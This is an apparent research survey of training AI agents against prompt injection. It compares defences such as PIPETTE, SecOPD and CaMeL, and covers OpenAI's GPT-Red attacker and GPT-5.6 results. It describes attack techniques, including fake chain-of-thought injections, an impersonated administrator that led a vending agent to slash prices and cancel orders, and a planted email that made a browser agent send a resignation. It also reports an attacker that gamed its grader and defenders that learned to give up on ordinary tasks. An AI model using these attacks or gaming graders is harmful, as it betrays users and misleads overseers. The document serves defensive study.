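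PIPETTE's attacks also made better training data. With the same two training methods as before, defenders trained on these attacks lost 8 of the 40 pairs on Qwen and 4 on Llama under reinforcement learning, and 1 and 2 under the other method. Across all four settings, they lost 15 of 160 pairs, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith. PIPETTE's attacker also had the highest success rate in training on both models (70.54% and 41.07%), so a more successful attacker doesn't necessarily produce a weaker defence.

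It is less clear that the coverage reward caused the improvement. PIPETTE's attacker trained on 12 task pairs per step, while the other attackers, with their default settings, trained on four. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE's attacker therefore had 3,000 draws from the 560 pairs, while the others had 1,000. More varied training can greatly improve an attacker by itself. When Yin and colleagues added a second benchmark to PISmith's training, its single-attempt success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rose from 24% to 52%. Training PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward would separate the two effects, but the published ablation covers only the defender's training.

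### Robust agents that do less work

Training on attacks can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. The next table shows each agent's benign utility, measured here as the percentage of 97 such tasks in AgentDojo that it completed with no attack. Before any training, Qwen completed 61.9% and Llama 40.2%.

| Source of attacks | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Qwen, supervised | Llama, reinforcement learning | Llama, supervised |
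|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 54.6 | 49.5 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| PISmith | 60.8 | 53.6 | 25.8 | 16.5 |
| PIPETTE | 59.8 | 58.8 | 35.1 | 29.9 |

In all six comparisons, reinforcement learning preserved more utility than supervised training, but supervised training gave a lower attack success rate. He et al. suggest that a model trained on recorded actions gets no correction when it departs from them, and so may learn to give up whenever ordinary text sounds like an instruction. An agent that gives up is also hard to hijack, which may explain part of supervised training's advantage in robustness.

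Reinforcement learning at least rewards the agent for finishing. With $u=1$ if it completes the user's task and $s=1$ if it carries out the attacker's, the reward for an attacked episode (one complete run of a task) is

$$r_{\text{defence}}=u\,(1-s).$$

An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway through its work gets 0, and so does one that sends the attacker the money, even though the two need opposite corrections. Similarly, every step in a successful episode gets credit, including needless hesitation.

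PIPETTE adds feedback on each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent writes. During training, the developer knows which text is the injection, so the system can calculate how probable each token would have been if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and how probable if it had been told to obey it. The token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15 scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The system subtracts the average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the advantage for the whole episode. Each token's advantage therefore changes by at most 0.2, rising if the token belongs to the user's task and falling if it serves the attacker's.

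The agent also learns to write out two checks before it acts. It looks for instructions in the latest tool output, and it confirms that each planned action serves the user's request. The model generates its own examples of this reasoning, so it doesn't need to copy a larger model.

He and colleagues tested these additions on Qwen, with ChatInject as the only attack. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Benign utility |
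|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 31.9 | 61.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| With written checks | 2.4 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| With checks and token feedback | 1.4 | 58.1 | 64.9 |

Most of the protection against this attack came from the outcome reward. The written checks, together with the examples that taught them, let the agent finish 48 more of the 420 attacked tasks. The evidence for token feedback is weaker, because benign utility rose by four tasks out of 97. This suggests that PIPETTE avoids a large loss of utility, but not that it makes agents better at ordinary work.

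### Search attacks on forty tasks

For the main comparison, He and colleagues trained three models with the full method and ran the two searches against each. The third model, GPT-OSS-20B, is an open model that OpenAI had already trained to give a user's instructions priority over text from tools. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs each defender lost, and its benign utility. It also includes SecOPD, another trained defence.

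| Model | Defence | Lost to TAP | Lost to genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3 | 7 | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 6 | 12 | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's training only | 20 | 37 | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 | 49.5% |

The reductions on the two larger models are far too big to be due to chance. On Llama, the difference between five losses and one could easily be chance. One loss in 40 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 13%, and even no losses in 40 is compatible with a rate of nearly 9%. The comparison does not include Qwen3-4B, the model with the largest gap in the first study.

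He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs because fixed attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B on them. They wanted to spend their computing budget on tasks known to be vulnerable. They describe the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of the success rate over all tasks.

Fixed attacks reveal little difference between the trained defences. Five attacks on AgentDojo had an average success rate of 0.43% against PIPETTE on Llama and 0.81% against Meta-SecAlign. On Agent Security Bench, which was also absent from training, the rates were 0.50% and 0.75%. AgentDojo is not entirely unfamiliar, however, because AgentDyn is an extension of it. The two share tools for email, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar, though no task appears in both.

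The searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write attacks and another to score them. A stronger model might find more attacks that work. The searches also used their public prompts unchanged, so the attacker had no information about PIPETTE, although He and colleagues say they assume an attacker who knows how the defence works. Giving the attacker a description of the mechanism had made a large difference against MELON. An attacker who knew about PIPETTE's two written checks could look for injections that pass both.

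### A newly trained attacker

Neither the main comparison nor the appendices test PIPETTE against a newly trained attacker. He et al. attacked the original models with reinforcement learning, trained the defenders once on the results, and then tested them with search-based attacks. They acknowledge that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that exist only in the hardened model, and add that a new attacker might succeed too rarely to learn anything. But RL-Hammer's easy second target and PISmith's extra weight for rare successes were designed to address that problem.

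Other researchers have also used trained attackers against defended models. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that a learned attacker succeeded in 21.88% of cases against a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, which had resisted every template-based attack. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each target, defended or not, and argues that this is the more realistic threat.

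Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test in *SecOPD*. They trained a new PISmith attacker against each of four finished versions of Qwen3.6-27B. The attacker had ten attempts at each of 1,024 text-processing cases, and the attack on a case counted as successful if any attempt worked. The other two columns come from AgentDojo, where the attack was fixed.

| Defence | New PISmith attacker | Fixed attack | Benign utility |
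|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

On the fixed attack alone, the GRPO defender would look the safest of the four. A newly trained attacker beat it in most cases.

In SecOPD, the model being trained answers a request that contains an injection. The original model sees the same request without the injection and scores each token of the answer. Tokens that only make sense as a response to the injection get low scores. Peng and colleagues argue that a single score for the whole answer works badly when, for example, the model answers the user's question properly and then adds the sentence the attacker wanted.

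However, their comparison doesn't isolate this effect. The GRPO defender's reward depended only on whether it followed the injection, so refusing earned the full reward, unlike under PIPETTE's outcome reward. That may account for much of the lost utility. The 9.0% also comes from only one attacker per defence, and the one that faced SecOPD may have got stuck, as several of the Go adversaries did.

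The injections in SecOPD's training data were simple insertions and a few standard tricks, not learned attacks. In this test, better feedback therefore protected the model against a fresh learned attacker without practice against one. But SecOPD lost 12 pairs to the genetic search in He and colleagues' comparison, where PIPETTE lost two. PIPETTE had trained on agent tasks like those in the test, whereas SecOPD had trained only on text. SecOPD's benign utility on AgentDojo is 90.7% according to its developers and 84.5% according to He and colleagues. Until someone trains an attacker against PIPETTE, it will be hard to say which defence is stronger.

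### Where the training attacks come from

Search can supply strong training attacks too. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with SecOPD's, searched for the best of 240 candidate injections for each training example. This takes a lot of computation because the search has to query the model repeatedly while the model is still changing. Across three adaptive attacks, including one based on reinforcement learning, the highest success rate was 13.3% against their defender and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task, the rates were 8.8% and 78.8%. They found no noticeable loss of utility on nine benchmarks.

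Part of that improvement came from a change to the training objective. Meta-SecAlign's objective discourages the model from moving too far from the undefended model's behaviour on attacked inputs, even though that behaviour needs to change. Chen and colleagues instead compare the model's behaviour with the undefended model's behaviour on clean inputs. They also published their optimised injections, and training on these still cut attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. Training on a list of attacks can evidently help when the attacks are strong, although it has worked poorly with weak ones.

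Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained attacker and defender together, each against current and past versions of the other. They then added supervised training on examples in which two larger models had completed their tasks safely under attack by the learned attackers. On 1,187 test cases, an attacker that revised its injections during each task succeeded as follows:

| Defender (Qwen3.5-9B) | Attack success |
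|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% |
| GRPO on fixed attacks | 39.8% |
| Trained with attacker, current versions only | 28.1% |
| Trained with attacker, current and past versions | 25.8% |
| The same, then supervised training | 0.2% |

Supervised training contributed far more than the contest between attacker and defender, and it didn't reduce benign utility, which was 77.9% before any training and 80.5% at the end. The supervised defenders in He and colleagues' study had copied what the original model did when nobody was attacking it. Zhang and colleagues' examples came from more capable models dealing with live attacks, which may be why their agent learned to continue working. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gains depended partly on the earlier contest, which supplied the defender's starting point and the attackers for the examples. The test attacker's weights were frozen, so the 0.2%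 doesn't show how the defender would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

### Isolating untrusted data

A developer can also limit what an injection can do even if it deceives the model. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, splits the agent in two. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a language like Python. A second model reads the untrusted emails and web pages but can't use tools. Security rules control how the plan may use the information the second model extracts. The plan is already fixed, so text in an email can't add a step to it.

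He and colleagues compared CaMeL with PIPETTE under the five fixed attacks on AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against CaMeL and 0.5% against PIPETTE. Under attack, CaMeL completed 37% of users' tasks and PIPETTE completed 58%. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 58% and PIPETTE 65%. On Llama, both completed 41% of tasks without an attack, but CaMeL again completed fewer under attack. Many tasks require an agent to read something before deciding what to do next, which is difficult with a plan written in advance.

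The comparison doesn't test CaMeL's main advantage, which is that its restrictions don't depend on having seen similar attacks before. They should therefore hold up better than learned behaviour against an attacker who keeps searching, but CaMeL faced only fixed attacks and neither of the two searches. Writing a complete plan may also be unusually hard for models as small as these.

Yin and colleagues point out that such systems suit agents with well-defined tools but don't help with tasks such as summarising a document, where the untrusted text shapes the answer. Writing accurate security rules for many different applications is also hard. Training works in both cases but offers no guarantee. Peng and colleagues recommend also restricting a trained agent's actions and access to tools.

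## OpenAI's GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI has trained attackers against agents that the public uses, beginning with the one built into its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, the company announced that it had trained a language model to attack this agent and retrained the agent on the attacks. In July 2026, it described a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, which had supplied training attacks for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna.

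### Attacking a browser agent

A browser agent may take dozens of steps after reading an injection, so an attacker can wait a long time to learn whether the attack worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company gave its attacker more feedback through a simulator, which ran the agent on a draft injection and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise and retest the draft several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, so it expected its own attacker to have an advantage over real attackers.

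The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies were new to OpenAI's human red-teamers, who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, and had not appeared in outside reports. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

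OpenAI calls its use of these discoveries a rapid response loop. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, the company trains an updated agent, concentrating on the attacks that still work. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI can also imitate attacks it sees criminals using. By the time of the announcement, all Atlas users had an agent retrained this way.

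The loop is more like Wu's repairs to KataGo than like pre-training, because it protects users only if OpenAI finds each new attack before criminals do. The announcement gives no success rates from before or after retraining, so it isn't clear how much the loop helped. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### What GPT-Red may change

GPT-Red attacks models with both direct and indirect injections. OpenAI's defence against both is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and text from tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to do this, but that model resisted only 5.2% of attacks in one test that Wallace and colleagues report.

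Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to have roughly the powers of a real attacker. It can change a single tool response, such as one search result or email, or a small set of unimportant files. It can't alter how a tool works or edit privileged files, such as the file that holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go.

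GPT-Red has more information about the defender than most criminals would. It can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, often with the probability of each token. A defender that resists GPT-Red should therefore be hard for a less informed attacker to beat in the same position. But a real attacker might plant text in several pages or emails that work together, and training doesn't include such attacks because of the single-edit rule.

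GPT-Red queries the defender by writing a draft to a file and passing the file to a tool. The tool inserts the draft, runs the defender, and returns the result with comments from other models acting as judges. GPT-Red can also write programs to run its experiments. In one case it tried five versions of a message five times each, and in another it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible PINs.

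Wallace and colleagues tested the tool's value separately, using an attacker they did not train. The attacker broke the defender in more test cases when it could refine one attack than when it made the same number of queries as independent attempts. The gap grew as the number of queries increased.

### The training loop

GPT-Red and a group of defenders train at the same time. Each iteration has seven steps:

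1. The system draws a task, with its conversation and files, and chooses a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as deleting a directory or sending out a password.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. The system checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns no reward.
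5. It inserts the attack, and the defender continues its work from that point.
6. It calculates both rewards. GPT-Red earns one for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two rewards are usually not opposites. As in AdvGame, the attacker therefore gains nothing by merely confusing the defender.

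The validity check in the fourth step stops GPT-Red from winning by changing things that no real attacker could reach. Programs and language models check, for example, that a fake tool response has the right format and isn't too long. In jailbreak training, the system also rejects messages that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the defender to translate or reword it.

Such checks can't catch every false success. In one example, a system message banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The grader counted Chinese characters as banned symbols, so the attacker won without getting the defender to do anything harmful. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. By the time OpenAI published GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.6, it had revised its grading of direct attacks to make the grader harder to exploit.

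### Ordinary tasks, many defenders

OpenAI already had a large supply of tasks for training models in ordinary work. Wallace and colleagues turned these into attack environments by interrupting the defender partway through a task and letting GPT-Red edit something the defender was about to read. The tasks include web research, email and calendars, calls to developers' own software, and programming. GPT-Red can also make images, and it produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt containing a web address where stolen data could be sent. OpenAI can also convert the tasks it adds to teach its models new skills, so attack training can grow along with the models' abilities.

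GPT-Red trained against many defenders because early attackers that faced only one often suffered mode collapse. A single trick is less likely to beat several defenders that are robust to different attacks, so the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored its attacks to each defender.

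OpenAI trained one attacker against several defenders and then used it to write attacks for a new model, so the variety in those attacks depends on how many methods that single attacker has learned. Vinitsky and colleagues did the opposite, training one robot against several adversaries.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red because criminals could use it, so outside researchers can't test other defences against it.

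### What the smaller experiments found

Wallace and colleagues studied self-play more closely in smaller runs, which are the only evidence for several of their claims about it. The defender was a smaller GPT-5 model, and the attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The runs used only direct injections, from a dataset called IH-Challenge.

The attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early. More elaborate attacks came later, including "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning so that it treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. The two sides therefore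 don't seem to have cycled through the same strategies, unlike the players in the two-door game.

The most important comparison was between defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model with the query tool, and a model that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. Liu and colleagues' comparison did not show whether rewriting requests would have helped without a learning attacker. In this comparison the frozen models also wrote attacks, so the advantage of self-play is more likely to come from the attacker's training.

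However, most of Wallace and colleagues' benchmarks for direct injections contain attacks from their own trained attackers, which may have favoured the defender trained against such an attacker. The experiment also doesn't show whether self-play has the same advantage for indirect injections, which are the greater danger to agents.

### GPT-Red against people

In late 2025, people competed to hijack AI agents in the public Indirect Prompt Injection challenge. OpenAI rebuilt the challenge's scenarios, which differ from those GPT-Red trained on, and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. According to OpenAI's July announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training did about as well as the contestants when it had only one attempt, and considerably better with the query tool, so some of GPT-Red's lead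 came from being able to practise. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator to the real agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. In another test, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 model that had not been trained to attack each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten different tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

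These results show that GPT-Red can attack systems it did not train against. An attacker that could only beat its training partners would be of little use in training a new model to resist attacks. GPT-Red's discoveries can also match those of real attackers. Outside researchers independently found the fake-reasoning attack at about the same time.

### How GPT-5.6 trained

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, and GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in that training. After GPT-Red's training was finished, OpenAI used it to write injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's ordinary reinforcement learning. The small experiments on self-play don't show how well training against a finished attacker works.

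It is also hard to tell how much of GPT-5.6's robustness came from GPT-Red, because Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. They compare GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ from it in many other ways and were mostly trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

OpenAI's technical paper says that practice began with GPT-5.2, but its announcement says it began with GPT-5.3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 resisted 65% of attacks on a test of known injections in emails and other connected services, and GPT-5.2 resisted 97%. If the announcement is right, OpenAI made most of its progress on that test without a learned attacker.

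The next table shows the main tests of GPT-5.6 that Wallace and colleagues report. OpenAI ran them all.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out indirect attacks | The strongest attacks, some sets of tasks, and all attacks on programming agents | Resisted between 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| GPT-Red attacking in the 2025 challenge's scenarios | The scenarios, and attacks revised in response to the model | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
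| Human attacks from the 2025 challenge | The attacks and the people who wrote them | None succeeded |
| Fake-reasoning attacks, sent directly | The individual attacks | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

To make the first test difficult, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, and excluded all attacks on programming agents from training. Some test cases were ambiguous or wrongly graded, so even a perfect model might not have scored 100%.

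In the July announcement, OpenAI reports that the training left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities intact and did not make it refuse legitimate requests by default, but gives no figures for this.

### New tasks, familiar attacker

The programming result is good evidence that robustness can carry over to a new kind of work. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks against programming agents, although it had not trained on attacks of that kind. However, GPT-Red had trained in programming environments, and it wrote attacks for both the training and the test. The test therefore shows how well GPT-5.6 resists a familiar attacker on a new kind of task, and is weaker evidence of how well it would resist an attacker that uses different methods.

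The exercise that used the challenge's scenarios is harder to pass because its attacker was iterative-adaptive. But that attacker was GPT-Red, which had also supplied GPT-5.6's training data.

The result can't be compared directly with the 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1, because the two figures count different things. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, while the GPT-5.6 figure is the share of queries that succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives it as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of twenty would succeed 54% of the time. Successes are probably concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios, which would bring the average below 54%, but an attacker who kept trying would still succeed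 much more often than 3.77% of the time.

Measured per attempt, the same attacker's success rate fell with each model release. GPT-Red had the least success with direct injections, only 0.05% of which succeeded against Sol.

Contestants with no connection to GPT-Red wrote the human attacks, so these are the best of the tests of resistance to other attackers. But the contestants wrote them for earlier models, and human attacks had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios even against GPT-5.1. Someone attacking GPT-5.6 could see which old methods fail and try others.

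Wallace and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise its messages while attacking the model, but its weights stayed the same, so it was not a new attacker. In Go, a new attacker still won most of its games after nine rounds of defence.

Such an attacker would probably have enough successes to learn from. If attempts are independent and 3.77% succeed, up to 46% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. For direct injections, where only 0.05% succeed, the share would be less than 1%, and training that starts from GPT-Red would take much longer to get started. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers against its newer models, and Wallace and colleagues expect each robust model to be a better training partner for the next attacker. Training an attacker this way would come close to providing the missing test if OpenAI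 reported the attacker's results against the old model and didn't only use it to train a new one.

### Attacks from outside OpenAI

A later test used attacks that did not come from GPT-Red. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, selected 1,810 attacks that people had made on agents in its competitions in early 2026. The attacks covered programming, computer use and other tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released in September. OpenAI had continued to train against attacks like GPT-Red's while developing Astra.

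| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks: share of attempts that succeeded | Gray Swan's attacks: estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack from the 2025 challenge, but its 27% failure rate here shows that it was still vulnerable to attacks written by people. These attacks were also older than GPT-5.6, so they can't have been designed to beat it. Gray Swan's attacks covered more kinds of work than the challenge's and had up to 15 attempts each.

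Astra did better than Sol on both tests. GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of 18, while the rate for Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of about 3, or 3.5 when the figures are converted into rough chances per attempt. This difference is consistent with part of the defence being specific to GPT-Red, but it isn't proof, because Gray Swan's attacks may be harder to defend against in some areas. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled and does not specify whether Sol had them too, so the improvement in the models themselves may be smaller than the difference in the table.

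Training on GPT-Red's attacks doesn't protect every model equally. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the new family, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. Its failure rate on these attacks was about 14 times Astra's, although both models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. These figures are for the September models. OpenAI released their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November.

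### Jailbreaks

GPT-5.6 improved less against jailbreaks than against injections. When the attacker could adapt over several turns, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI warned that this test was still changing and that its results were only a rough guide. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and longer conversations, so the result fits the general pattern that defences work best against attacks like those used in training.

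Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, slightly more than the entire training of Tseng and colleagues' hardened Go program used, and OpenAI's chips were faster. The company planned to continue the search after release and to fix and retest whatever it found.

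For Astra, OpenAI designed a better test of robustness to unfamiliar attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. It also used adaptive attackers that it describes as quite different from those in training. Astra improved on earlier models, which OpenAI calls promising evidence that robustness generalises. Because these attackers were held out, the results are stronger evidence than another test with GPT-Red would be, but OpenAI does not say that the attackers were trained against the finished Astra.

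### Other laboratories

Other companies also train their models to resist attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a model trained with reinforcement learning on attacks, which may come from people, prompted models or real incidents. They group Google's published work on defending Gemini with studies that either prompted a model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few environments.

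The companies publish different measures, so their results are difficult to compare. In early 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published success rates for up to 200 attempts. OpenAI and Google had not, and Google had given only relative improvements. OpenAI has since published results for up to 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test.

Anthropic's figures show why the number of attempts matters. Superalign reproduces the company's results for Claude Opus 4.6 against Shade, an automated attack system. When the model controlled a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.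 Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts, with or without the safeguards.

Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, describes a public test of the same model. People sent about 6,000 emails to an agent built on Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The agent was explicitly told never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, and the attackers had one narrow goal. Shade's results on computer use show that this success might not extend to an agent with more to do. Willison thinks the laboratories' training has made injections much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.
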